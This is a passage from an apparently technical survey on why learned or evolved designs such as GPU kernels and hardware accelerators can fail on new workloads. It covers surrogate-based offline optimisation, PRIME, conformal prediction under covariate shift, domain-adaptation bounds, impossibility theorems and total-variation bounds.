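*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence from other hardware. It tested evolved programs in CUDA, the language for Nvidia's GPUs, on input sizes that the search had not used. Programs for two simple neural-network operations performed worse on these sizes, but programs for a more complex network, ResNet, kept their advantage.

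The experiments also don't test the feedback bound directly. The bound applies to workloads drawn at random from one distribution, whereas Gallego chose the three measured configurations by hand and made the fourth deliberately different. The 30% failure rate therefore combines the effect of reusing workloads with the effect of workload shift. A model that knew the measured sizes could have specialised its first program to them, before receiving any feedback.

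The best evidence that the search itself contributed to the failures comes from three of the failed runs, in which Gallego went back and measured each successive winner on the held-out configuration. The search score and the held-out score behaved similarly until the specialised code appeared. After that, the search score kept rising, but on the held-out configuration the program became slower than the original or gave wrong results. In those runs, an earlier, lower-scoring version would have been better to use.

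## How optimising a surrogate leads to designs outside its data

Gallego's searches ran every program they scored, so each score was accurate at least for the configurations measured. When a surrogate supplies the scores, the search can select a design because of a prediction that nobody has checked. The purest case is offline model-based optimisation, where the developer has a fixed collection of designs with measured scores, cannot measure more during the search, and wants a design better than any in the collection. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes the usual approach as fitting a surrogate to the collection and then searching for the design with the best predicted score.

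### How selection favours overestimates

Suppose a search compares 1,000 equally good designs, where higher scores are better and the surrogate's prediction for each design has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Averaged over all the designs, the predictions are about right. But the design with the highest predicted score is the one with the largest error, as with the 100 useless program changes in the previous section, and the largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2σ.

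| Designs compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) call this overestimate the "selection tax". They show that for 1,000 designs it cannot exceed about 5.3σ if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

The overestimate often does little harm, because real designs differ in quality. Suppose the true scores also follow a normal distribution, and the surrogate explains 90% of their variance (an R² of 0.9). The surrogate then overestimates the winner among 1,000 designs by only about 1σ. The winner's true score is 3.1 standard deviations above the average design, compared with 3.2 for the best of the 1,000.

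Searching for the best predicted design leads to much larger overestimates when some predictions are less reliable than others. If ten of the 1,000 equally good designs in the earlier example are unfamiliar, with errors five times as large, the surrogate's typical error rises by only about 11%. But the search picks one of those ten about 95% of the time, and the average overestimate of the chosen design rises to 7.7σ.

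Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an almost perfect R² and still lead the search to the worst design. For example, suppose 10,000 designs have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the surrogate predicts every score exactly except that of the worst design, which it scores at 1.01, its R² is 0.999 and the search picks the worst design. Conversely, if a surrogate's predictions are all far too high but rank the designs correctly, the search still finds the best one.

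Random checks are a poor way to find rare overestimates. If a surrogate badly overrates one design in 1,000, a check of 100 random designs will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a pool of 1,000 will contain at least one such design 63% of the time, and the search may well select it. Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the winners instead. The developer draws a fresh pool, uses the surrogate to pick the winner, measures only that design, and repeats. If 59 winners in a row are about as good as predicted, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the surrogate badly overrates the winner in fewer than 5% of pools. Showing that the winner is also close to the best in its pool takes more measurements, in the worst case a number proportional to the size of the pool.

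This kind of audit was tested on 432 surrogates, using tasks where every design's true score was known. With enough measurements, the audit results had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with search quality, while the correlation for R² fell as low as 0.33. An audit stops being valid when the developer retrains the surrogate or changes how the search generates candidates.

### Why the errors grow outside the data

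In a made-up example, a design has one setting, x, and its true score is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. The measured designs cover only the range from 0 to 0.5. The best straight line through them is about 1.5x + 0.04, with an error of at most about 0.04 over that range. At x = 1 the line predicts 1.54, but the true score is 1. At x = 3 it predicts 4.54, but the true score is −3. A search for the highest predicted score picks the largest x allowed. More measurements between 0 and 0.5 would not help, because the line already fits well there.

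Staying inside the data would also be a mistake in this case, because the best measured design scores only 0.75 and the best possible one lies outside the measured range. A developer who wants an improvement usually has to let the search leave the data, but it is hard to decide how far.

Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, but training them also reduces the error only on the data. *ROOT* (2025) notes that surrogates often predict erratically outside the data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes how errors propagate from step to step when a search follows the surrogate's slope. A wrong slope takes the search further from the data, where the next slope is likely to be less reliable.

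In *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management* (2025), Zhu, Lu and colleagues prove a general but weak limit on this error. The average overestimate rises by at most a constant times the difference between the distribution of proposals and that of the data. If scores and predictions all lie between −1 and 1, no prediction can be more than 2 too high. The limit reaches this maximum once a quarter of the probability has moved to different designs, even if the surrogate is perfect on its data.

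### Remedies and what they assume

A conservative surrogate is trained to predict poor performance for designs unlike those in the data. During training, the developer runs short searches against the current surrogate and adds a penalty that lowers the predicted performance of the designs they find. This assumes that the short searches find the same kinds of errors as the final one. If the penalty is too small, overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the surrogate underestimates real improvements.

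Another approach restricts the search instead of changing the predictions. The developer fits a second model to the distribution of measured designs and allows only proposals to which this model assigns a high probability. This assumes that good designs lie close to the measured ones and that the second model can identify them. In chip design, where most combinations of settings fail to compile or run, the second assumption is doubtful.

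Qi, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*, treat the proposed designs as a target domain, a new population on which the surrogate must predict well using measurements from the old one. Their surrogate converts a design into a list of internal features and predicts the score from those. Training pushes the features of proposed designs to have the same distribution as those of measured designs. If the proposals are very different from the measured designs, the features can match only by losing the information that separates good designs from bad ones, so the predictions fall towards the average score in the data. That average is below the score of the best measured design, which discourages the search from moving so far from the data.

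The method assumes that features that match across the two groups also mean the same thing in both. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to predict accurately on an arbitrary unseen distribution. But their algorithm chooses the target distribution itself, so it can adjust the proposed designs as well as the features.

### PRIME and hardware accelerators

The best-known use of a conservative surrogate in hardware is PRIME, which Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, built to design chips from old simulation results. An accelerator in their main experiments has ten settings, such as memory sizes and the number of processing units, which gives about 453 million combinations. The score is the time the chip takes to run an application, so lower is better and an optimistic error is a predicted time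 that is too short. Training minimises

mean (predicted time − simulated time)² − α × mean predicted time on designs found by practice searches − β × mean predicted time on infeasible designs

The second and third terms raise the predicted times for suspicious designs and for designs that failed in the simulator. To choose α and β, Kumar and colleagues set aside the best 20% of the training designs and checked whether the surrogate ranked them correctly. They did not use its prediction error, because conservative training deliberately makes the predicted values inaccurate.

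Across nine applications, PRIME's designs were on average 2.46 times as fast as the best design in its data and 1.54 times as fast as designs from an evolutionary search that ran the simulator as it went. The table shows four of the nine applications.

| Application | Best in data (ms) | Evolutionary search (ms) | PRIME (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (image classification) | 410.8 | 238.6 | 207.4 |
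| M6 (object detection) | 369.9 | 120.5 | 131.5 |
| t-RNN decoder (speech) | 890.2 | 770.9 | 132.9 |
| t-RNN encoder (speech) | 584.7 | 865.1 | 130.7 |

Kumar and colleagues deliberately used poor data. They sampled designs at random and kept at most 8,000 of the slowest feasible ones, so the 2.46 figure measures improvement over a weak starting point. PRIME's advantage over the evolutionary search comes mostly from the two speech networks and averages about 4% on the other seven applications. On the encoder, the evolutionary search ended with a design slower than one already in PRIME's collection of slow designs. Kumar and colleagues suspect such searches get stuck early.

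The experiment also doesn't show that PRIME's top prediction was reliable. Each run simulated the 256 designs with the best predictions and reported the fastest, so the simulator could rule out up to 255 designs whose performance PRIME had overestimated. This is a sensible way to use a surrogate, but it is not purely offline.

For applications outside the training data, the surrogate also receives a description of the application, including its size and the number of operations of each type. Kumar and colleagues report that, across four tests on such applications, PRIME's designs were on average 1.26 times as fast as those from an evolutionary search. In two of the tests, the two methods' results were within about 2% of each other. One of these two may contain a copying error, because the times for MobileNetV2 are identical to those reported elsewhere for a set of six applications.

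The gain comes from the other two tests, which used the same two new applications under different limits on chip area. One application was the speech decoder, which is similar in size to the speech encoder used in training. The decoder has 19 feed-forward operations and 19 megabytes of parameters, while the encoder has 18 operations and 21.6 megabytes. The other was U-Net, an image network that resembles the training applications less closely. The published times are averages over both applications, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from U-Net.

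### Results on newer benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested PRIME on five engineering problems with design constraints. It found no feasible design for two spacecraft trajectories or a welded beam. It improved on the best measured design for a process-synthesis problem but fell short of the best measured design for a truss. They argue that PRIME treats unfamiliar and infeasible designs alike, although the two should be handled differently. These results are limited evidence about PRIME's value for accelerators, because Zhu and colleagues have a competing method, COOREM, and none of the problems involves chips. The results do suggest that PRIME's penalties need retuning for each task.

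COOREM estimates the two risks separately and backtracks when a design seems too unlike the data. It found feasible designs for all five problems. But on one of the spacecraft trajectories, its final design had an objective value of 12.92, compared with 11.92 for the best design in the data (lower is better), so the developer would have done better to reuse the old design.

Newer work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies poor coverage of the best designs as the key difficulty, and lists conservative, invariant and ranking-based surrogates among recent remedies. Ranking-based surrogates learn to order designs, which fits Ma and Zhao's result that order is what matters. But the data determine neither the order nor the scores of designs outside their range.

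### Intervals for proposed designs

Unlike these remedies, conformal prediction puts a limit on how wrong a prediction is likely to be. In the simplest version, the developer sets some measured designs aside, calculates the surrogate's error on each, and finds the distance that about 90% of the errors fall within. If a new design comes from the same distribution as those designs, its true score lies within that distance of its prediction with at least 90% probability. This works for any surrogate, but a poor one gives wide intervals.

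Proposed designs come from a different distribution, so each measured design needs a weight, the density ratio:

w(x) = p_design(x) / p_data(x)

Here p_design(x) is the probability (or probability density) with which the design procedure proposes x, and p_data(x) is the same for the process that produced the data. Errors on designs that the procedure would often propose therefore count for more. The new design also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, the 90% interval is infinite.

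Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, extended this method to what they call feedback covariate shift, where the measurements that train the surrogate also determine which designs the search proposes. For each measured design, their method recalculates the error and the weight as if the new design, with a possible score, had replaced that design in the training data. A developer with plenty of data can instead keep the set-aside designs out of training and use the ordinary weights.

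In the experiments, the training designs are a uniform sample, and the procedure draws new designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted score). At λ = 0 the proposed designs resemble the training designs, and a larger λ favours designs with higher predicted scores. The next table works through a made-up case in which all 384 set-aside designs have a predicted score of 0.3 and the proposed design has one of 1.5.

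| λ | Weight of the new design, relative to one measured design | Share of total weight | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% | finite |
| 2 | 11 | 2.8% | finite |
| 4 | 122 | 24% | infinite |
| 6 | 1,339 | 78% | infinite |

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method using 8,192 fluorescent protein variants whose brightness other researchers had already measured. The intervals contained the true value in about 90% of trials, as intended, and widened as λ rose. With only 96 training proteins and λ = 4, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness. For red fluorescence, the average prediction kept improving as λ rose, so a developer who looked only at the predictions would have had no reason to stop raising it. Beyond λ = 2, however, the procedure became less likely to propose a protein whose whole interval was above the brightness of a known parent protein.

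In a second experiment, on the proteins that form a virus's shell, hardly any intervals were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using λ = 4 or 5 in that case.

The 90% coverage applies to a random proposal, not to one the developer picks afterwards. If the developer draws 1,000 proposals and keeps the one whose interval has the highest lower end, the selection effect returns. The method suits randomised procedures better than ordinary searches. A search that always returns the design with the highest prediction puts all its probability on that design. Unless the design is among the measured ones, it then receives all the weight and the interval is infinite.

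The procedure may propose only designs that could have appeared in the data, because for any other design p_data is zero and the ratio is undefined. PRIME's training set breaks this condition because Kumar and colleagues kept only slow designs, which excluded the fast ones PRIME was meant to find. In the synthetic test in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), the training designs lie between −1.5 and 1.5 and the candidates between 1.55 and 3, so Fannjiang and colleagues' theorem would not cover those candidates either.

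### Choosing a design procedure

Many projects need only some of their designs to succeed. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, therefore test whole design procedures instead of individual designs. The developer lists the candidate procedures, for instance one search with 100 values of λ, and sets a success criterion, such as that at least 10% of the designs exceed a given score. For each procedure, the method estimates

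share of proposals predicted to succeed + weighted average of (actual success − predicted success) on held-out designs

where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the weights are again density ratios. Suppose the surrogate predicts that 30% of a procedure's designs will succeed, but on the weighted held-out designs its predictions are 17 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 13%. If its standard error is 1.5 points, the estimate is two standard errors above the required 10%, and a procedure that just missed the criterion would do this well about 2.3% of the time.

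That would be enough evidence for a single procedure if the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. With 100 procedures on the list, a union bound lowers the limit to 0.1% for each, so the method would reject this one. If the density ratios are known, there is at least a 90% probability that every procedure the method selects meets the criterion, though it may select none.

The further the proposals are from the data, the less evidence there is. If a procedure spreads its proposals evenly over 1% of the designs the data cover, only about 50 of 5,000 held-out designs have any weight. The standard error is then large, and the method may reject a procedure that would have worked. Fannjiang and Park consider this desirable, since the data can't show that the procedure succeeds. They also adapted conformal prediction to the same task, but that version was so conservative that it never selected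 a procedure.

With known density ratios, Fannjiang and Park's method kept its error rate below the chosen limit in simulated design tasks. The ratio is known when the developer draws both the data and the proposals from explicit distributions. Most hardware searches modify designs step by step, so nobody can write down the distribution of their results. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) suggests training a classifier to distinguish proposals from measured designs and calculating the ratio from its output. The developer can generate as many proposals as needed, but the number of measured designs stays fixed. When Fannjiang and Park estimated the ratios, their method no longer had its guarantee but still chose successful procedures more effectively than the alternatives.

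An estimated ratio can also fail to reflect important ways in which a design differs from the data. *ConfHit* (2026), a method for generated molecules, estimates the ratio from four numbers that its property predictor computes for each molecule. This makes the estimate stable, but two molecules with the same four numbers get the same ratio, even if one is unlike anything in the data.

Both guarantees also require a given design's score to have the same distribution in use as in the data. For a protein, the relationship between design and score is fixed by nature. An accelerator's speed, however, depends on the applications it runs. If those change, the old measurements describe a different quantity, and weighting the designs differently cannot correct for that.

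## Why performance under an unknown shift cannot be bounded

A developer often knows some features of new workloads, such as their sizes and settings, before anyone has run the design on them. In machine learning terms, the workloads used to make the design come from a source distribution and are labelled with their measured results. The workloads in use come from a target distribution and are unlabelled at first. Without further assumptions, labelled source data and unlabelled target data are not enough to bound the design's performance on the target distribution.

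### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a developer has measured a design only on type A workloads, where it takes 1/3 of the baseline's time. The new workloads are all of an unfamiliar type C. On these, the design might also take 1/3 of the baseline's time, or it might take 4 times as long as the baseline. Nobody has timed the design on type C, so the developer's measurements and the descriptions of the new workloads are the same in both cases.

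Any method that computes an upper bound on the design's mean time from these data gives the same bound in both worlds, because the data are the same. The bound must be at least 4 to be true in the slow world, but a bound that high can't show the developer that the design beats the baseline in the fast world. If the data are randomly sampled, a method whose bound is true with 95% probability in the slow world must also output 4 or more with 95% probability in the fast one. The mean time in the slow world could equally have been 400 or any larger number, so no finite bound is always safe.

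Using an estimate instead of a bound does not help. The two true values are 11/3 apart, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 11/6 (about 1.8) in one of the worlds.

More timings of type A and more descriptions of type C would not help, because they would be the same in both worlds. The developer needs information that differs between the two worlds. Reading the code sometimes provides it, as with GPT-5.5's Fourier transform program, which had an obvious slow path for unmeasured lengths. Running the design on a few type C workloads also provides it. Getting this information is easier for design systems than for, say, medical image classifiers, where an expert has to supply each label.

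### Covariate shift and label shift

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for classifiers. The proof assumes that the developer knows exactly the source distribution, including its labels, and the distribution of target inputs. Even then, the developer can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if these facts uniquely determine how labels depend on inputs in the target.

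The proof again uses two possible worlds. If both remain consistent with the developer's data, they give different label probabilities for some inputs. A classifier that predicts, for each of those inputs, a label that is more likely in the second world than in the first will have a higher error in the first. The developer's data are the same in both worlds, so no method of estimating accuracy, including the one that Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper, works for every kind of shift.

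Covariate shift and label shift are two common assumptions about how data change. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

In a made-up example, a developer records whether each workload is small or large and whether the design ran faster or slower than the baseline. Large workloads then rise from 26% to 50% of the total. The table shows what each assumption implies for 1,000 new workloads.

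| | Small, faster | Small, slower | Large, faster | Large, slower | Slower in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original workloads | 720 | 20 | 180 | 80 | 10% |
| New, under covariate shift | 486 | 14 | 346 | 154 | 17% |
| New, under label shift | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 50% |

Both sets of new workloads contain 500 small and 500 large ones, so the sizes don't show which assumption is right. Covariate shift is plausible if size itself causes the slowdown, for instance because large workloads don't fit in fast memory. Label shift is plausible if the slowdown has an unrecorded cause that tends to occur in large workloads and has become more common, such as unevenly distributed data. An engineer who understands the hardware may be able to tell which explanation is right, but a statistical method with only these data cannot.

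Garg and colleagues' example has two classes of points that follow overlapping bell curves. They state that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier, but their proof contains a sign error. The two error rates are the same if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier separates them at the midpoint. This doesn't affect the general result, which needs only one classifier whose error rates differ under the two assumptions.

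### A bound with an unobservable term

The best-known bound for shifts of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to rules that answer a yes-or-no question about each input, such as whether a design will give the correct output for a given workload. For every rule h in a chosen family,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + λ

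The divergence measures how much the disagreement between two rules in the family can differ between the source and target distributions. Any two rules disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares, over all pairs of rules, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the joint error of h*, the single rule with the lowest sum of source error and target error.

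The proof has three steps. First, on the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Second, the share of inputs on which they disagree is larger on the target than on the source by at most half the divergence. Third, on the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these steps gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the divergence without target labels, but this takes a lot of data. For rules with a single cut-off, 1,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution add a sampling term of about 0.55 at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 42,000. Unlabelled workloads are often easy to collect, so this is usually manageable.

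The problem with λ is more basic, because it includes the target error of h*, which nobody can measure without target labels. For example, a developer has a GPU program that processes rows of numbers in blocks of 256 and may have a padding fault like the one in Sarkar's softmax program. The developer has tested 100 row lengths (256, 512 and so on up to 25,600) and found every output correct. The new rows are each one number shorter (255, 511 and so on). The family contains rules of the form "correct up to some length, wrong beyond it", and the developer's rule is that the program is correct at every length.

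| | No padding fault | Padding fault |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the developer's rule | 0% | 0% |
| Half the divergence | 1% | 1% |
| λ | 0% | 100% |
| Bound on target error | 1% | 101% |
| Actual target error | 0% | 100% |

The developer can observe only the first two rows, and they are identical. The divergence is small because the old and new lengths alternate, so any interval of lengths contains almost the same share of each. In the faulty case, every cut-off that accepts the old lengths also accepts the new ones, so no rule in the family does well on both.

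Adding rules that check whether a length is a multiple of 256 would reduce λ to zero in both cases. But one of those rules, "correct only at multiples of 256", agrees with the developer's rule on every old length and disagrees with it on every new one, so half the divergence rises to 100%. A richer family makes λ smaller only by making the divergence larger, and here the bound becomes vacuous even for the sound program.

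Ben-David and colleagues had natural language in mind, where it is often reasonable to assume that λ is small. For example, two users of a spam filter receive different email but mostly agree on what counts as spam. Later bounds usually also contain a term that nobody can estimate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of results and marks 16 as having such a term. The others need something extra, such as labelled target data or an assumption that the target is a mixture of known sources. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that most assumptions in this field are untestable in practice, and that few researchers try to test them even in controlled experiments.

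### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a better learning algorithm cannot remove the need for both a small divergence and a small λ. Together, the two conditions are enough for success, but no algorithm that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data is guaranteed to succeed with only one of them, even if covariate shift holds.

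The proof for each case uses two target worlds with the same labels on the source inputs and opposite labels on the target inputs. Whatever classifier the algorithm produces, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Therefore, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, one of the worlds gives an error of at least 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, with probability at least one half.

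Covariate shift holds in both worlds because the source and target share no inputs, so no input's label can differ between them. Likewise, in the row-length example, the result for each length stays fixed, but the measured results give no information about the new lengths.

Garg and colleagues confirm that, under covariate shift, the source distribution fixes the target error if it also covers the target inputs. A developer who knew that distribution could then calculate the error by reweighting. But Ben-David and colleagues point out that their examples still work if the source gives the target inputs a tiny probability. If the unusual row lengths make up one in a million source workloads, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. Otherwise, the sample tells the developer no more about those row lengths than if the source had excluded them.

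Reweighting can also make decisions worse. Suppose the source workloads are spread evenly over sizes from 0 to 1. The learned design beats the baseline on sizes up to 0.7, loses between 0.7 and 0.9, and wins again above 0.9. The developer must pick one cut-off and use the learned design below it. The best choice is 0.7, which gives up the gains above 0.9. If all the new workloads are larger than 0.9, reweighting moves the cut-off to 1. This corrects every decision if the design still wins at those sizes, but changes every decision from right to wrong if it now loses there. The sizes of the new workloads are the same in either case, so the developer cannot use them to tell which case holds.

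Learning new features doesn't solve this problem either. Domain-adversarial training, like Qi and colleagues' invariant surrogate, adjusts a network's features until source and target inputs look alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, observes that matching the inputs cannot create labels where the source has no information. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that a useful representation requires some information about the target. If a representation works well on one target that includes unseen examples, relabelling those examples can produce another target on which it works badly.

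### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

People often cite *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) to explain why learned designs fail on new workloads. The paper proves that every search algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better than average on one class of problems does correspondingly worse on the rest.

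Suppose there are three designs, each either fast or slow, and all eight combinations are equally likely. If a search measures the first design and it is slow, four combinations remain, and the second and third designs are each fast in two of them. The measurement gives no information about which design to measure next, so on average every order of measurement finds a fast design equally soon.

The 1997 proof assumes that every possible function from designs to scores is equally likely, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the result holds for a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among the designs always produces a function in the set. Very few sets meet this condition.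 With four designs that are each fast or slow, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of functions do.

The set of real design problems is probably not closed under permutation. If a program's speed changes gradually with its tile size, shuffling the speeds among the tile sizes gives a jagged function that no hardware would produce. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint argue that the same is likely true of the problem classes that matter in practice. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that groups of algorithms differ in efficiency on restricted sets of functions.

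The theorem therefore doesn't explain why FSW came last on the bin-packing benchmarks, because it is consistent with a rule doing well on every workload anyone will ever meet and losing only on problems that never occur. It does imply that learned search methods and optimisers, even with perfect measurements, can beat other methods only if their problems have some structure to exploit. The two-worlds argument assumes much less. It requires only that both worlds are possible, not that they are equally likely or that every other world is possible too.

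### Why design systems are harder than classifiers

Most of this theory concerns classification, where the worst result is an error on every input. Redko and colleagues define losses on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier's error rate rises by at most one percentage point if 1% of its inputs change. But if 1% of workloads change to a type on which a design takes 1,000 times as long as before, the mean time becomes about 11 times as long.

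Such slowdowns can grow with input length, as they do in GPT-5.5's Fourier transform program. Its direct calculation needs about n / log₂ n times as much arithmetic as the fast method at length n. That ratio is 32 at the held-out length of 256, 341 at 4,096 and about 50,000 at one million. A time-out caps the measured running time, but the user still gets no answer.

Bounds also become looser when performance jumps at some threshold. People often extend measurements to new workloads by assuming that similar workloads take similar times. That assumption failed for Opus's binary-field program when its tables no longer fitted in the GPU's registers. Such thresholds depend on the chip as well as the program, so a new GPU can move them even if the workloads stay the same. A bound that allows for a jump anywhere must allow for one just beyond the last measured size.

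Many users may share one design, each with their own workloads. If a supplier gives 100 customers separate bounds at 95% confidence, about five of the bounds could be false. A single bound on the average over all customers avoids this but hides large differences between them. Suppose five of the 100 customers send only type B workloads from the two-workload example. The average time is 0.52, below the baseline of 1, but those five customers wait four times as long as before. Widely used classifiers have the same problem, but their errors are limited in size.

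Finally, users may change their workloads because of the design. If a program is fast at multiples of 256, users may pad their data to those lengths, which improves its average speed. But a cloud service that advertises a threefold speed-up may attract customers with type B workloads and push the share of those workloads past the break-even point of 18%. The target distribution then depends on the design, so even a perfect sample of workloads from before the release describes the wrong population. The Ben-David bound assumes that the developer has unlabelled inputs from the target, but these don't exist until after the release.

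### The reply that real shifts are structured

Critics of this worst-case theory point out that many models work well on data quite unlike their training data. Learned designs have had similar successes. Celo2 trained a model a million times larger than its sample tasks, and 37 of Gallego's 53 winning programs also beat the original on a configuration he had deliberately made different. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) argues that bounds based on the distance between distributions are often too pessimistic, because source and target may be related in ways the distance doesn't capture.

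Some results assume that a list of possible ways to describe the inputs, known in advance, includes one under which the target resembles the source and the same description gets the same label in both. The remaining task is to find that description. Suppose a developer has timed small workloads in 16-bit arithmetic, which all ran fast, and large ones in 32-bit arithmetic, which all ran slowly. The new workloads are small 32-bit ones and large 16-bit ones. Either size or precision could explain the old results, and the two explanations make opposite predictions for every new workload. No amount of unlabelled data can decide between them, but timing a few of the new workloads can. In other cases, the source data alone rule out one explanation, or the unlabelled workloads do so because they resemble the old ones under only one description.

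Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue more directly that nobody chose the true labels to make a given classifier fail, and that if the worst case were common, people would often see an accuracy of exactly 0%. Their method trains a second, simple classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target. If even the critic can't disagree much on the target, they conclude that the true labels probably don't either. They add the critic's extra disagreement to the source error to get a bound.

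The bound was tested on 11 collections of images with many kinds of shift. For classifiers trained without domain-adversarial methods, the most conservative version held every time, but on average it was 28 percentage points from the true error. A tighter version was 15 points off and held in 98.9% of cases. Four earlier methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data were 7 to 11 points off on average, but they underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases.

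This is good evidence that shifts between image collections are rarely close to the worst case. The assumption weakens with domain-adversarial training, where the tighter version held in only 75% of cases. Such training makes the network represent source and target data similarly, which removes the differences that a critic needs in order to disagree.

Rosenfeld and Garg accept that no bound is possible without assumptions. They assume that the true labels disagree with the classifier no more than the critic does, and they note that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Nobody can check the assumption on a new target without labels. In their experiments, it held on past shifts, all between sets of images.

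There is less reason to expect it to hold for GPU programs. In the row-length example, a critic limited to a single cut-off would find almost no extra disagreement on the new lengths, so the method would estimate an error of about 1% even for the faulty program, which is always wrong on those lengths. A critic that could check for multiples of 256 would detect the danger, but the developer would have to think to include that feature. The method also assumes that the target is fixed independently of the classifier, which is not true when users change their workloads to suit a design.

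## Bounds that hold when the shift is limited in a stated way

A developer who can bound how much the workload will change can often bound how much worse the design will perform, though no bound covers every possible change. In the earlier two-workload example, the learned design takes time 1/3 on type A and 4 on type B, so its mean time rises from 0.52 to 2.17 when type B goes from 5% to 50% of the workloads. The bound a developer can put on the new mean before the change happens depends on how they state the size of the shift.

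### Density ratios and total variation

The density ratio compares how common each workload is after the shift with how common it was before. Type A falls from 95% to 50%, a ratio of 0.53, and type B rises from 5% to 50%, a ratio of 10. If no ratio exceeds 10, no workload contributes more than ten times as much to the mean as before, so

new mean ≤ 10 × 0.517 = 5.17

This is true but useless, since no workload takes longer than 4.

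The total-variation distance is the share of workloads that would have to change type to turn the old mix into the new one, which is 45% here. At worst, each of them moves from the fastest type to the slowest, so

new mean ≤ 0.517 + 0.45 × (4 − 1/3) = 2.17

The bound is exact because the example is this worst case. Both bounds assume that the design's running time on each workload stays the same, but a new GPU could change it.

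The density-ratio bound is loose because it uses only the old mean. A developer who kept the individual times can compute a tighter bound. If no workload becomes more than ten times as common, the worst possible new mix consists entirely of the slowest tenth of the old workloads. That tenth is half type B and half type A, which again gives 2.17.

The density ratio fails completely if type B never occurred before the shift, because the ratio is then infinite. The total-variation distance is 0.5, and the bound becomes

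new mean ≤ 1/3 + 0.5 × (longest possible time − 1/3)

This gives a bound of 2.17 if the developer knows that no workload takes longer than 4. But a developer who has never run type B can't know that, and may have to use the time-out instead. With a time-out of 60, the bound is about 30.

A developer can also use the total-variation bound to work out how much change a design can tolerate. Starting from the 5% mix, the learned design still beats the baseline if the distance stays below 0.13, which keeps type B below the break-even point of about 18%. The developer can check this limit by counting workloads if the logs record each one's type, but can only guess whether it holds if type B differs from type A in some way that nobody records.

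The total-variation bound grows in proportion to the size of the shift, and no valid bound using the same information can grow more slowly. Moving a share t of the workloads from the fastest type to the slowest raises the mean running time by exactly t times the difference between their running times, so a smaller bound would be false in that case. Bounds based on how far workloads move cannot be tightened without more information either. If running time rises by c seconds for each unit of size, making every workload one unit larger raises the mean by exactly c seconds. A tighter bound therefore requires knowing more about the design or the shift.

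### Guarantees for a whole class of problems

For some learned optimisers, a developer can avoid assumptions about distributions by finding the worst result on any problem in a stated class. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* does this with performance estimation, a technique that Drori and Teboulle introduced in 2014. The simplest version of the optimiser follows the gradient downhill, then moves a little further in the direction of its latest movement. Training determines only two numbers per step, the step size and the strength of this momentum, and uses ten sample problems.

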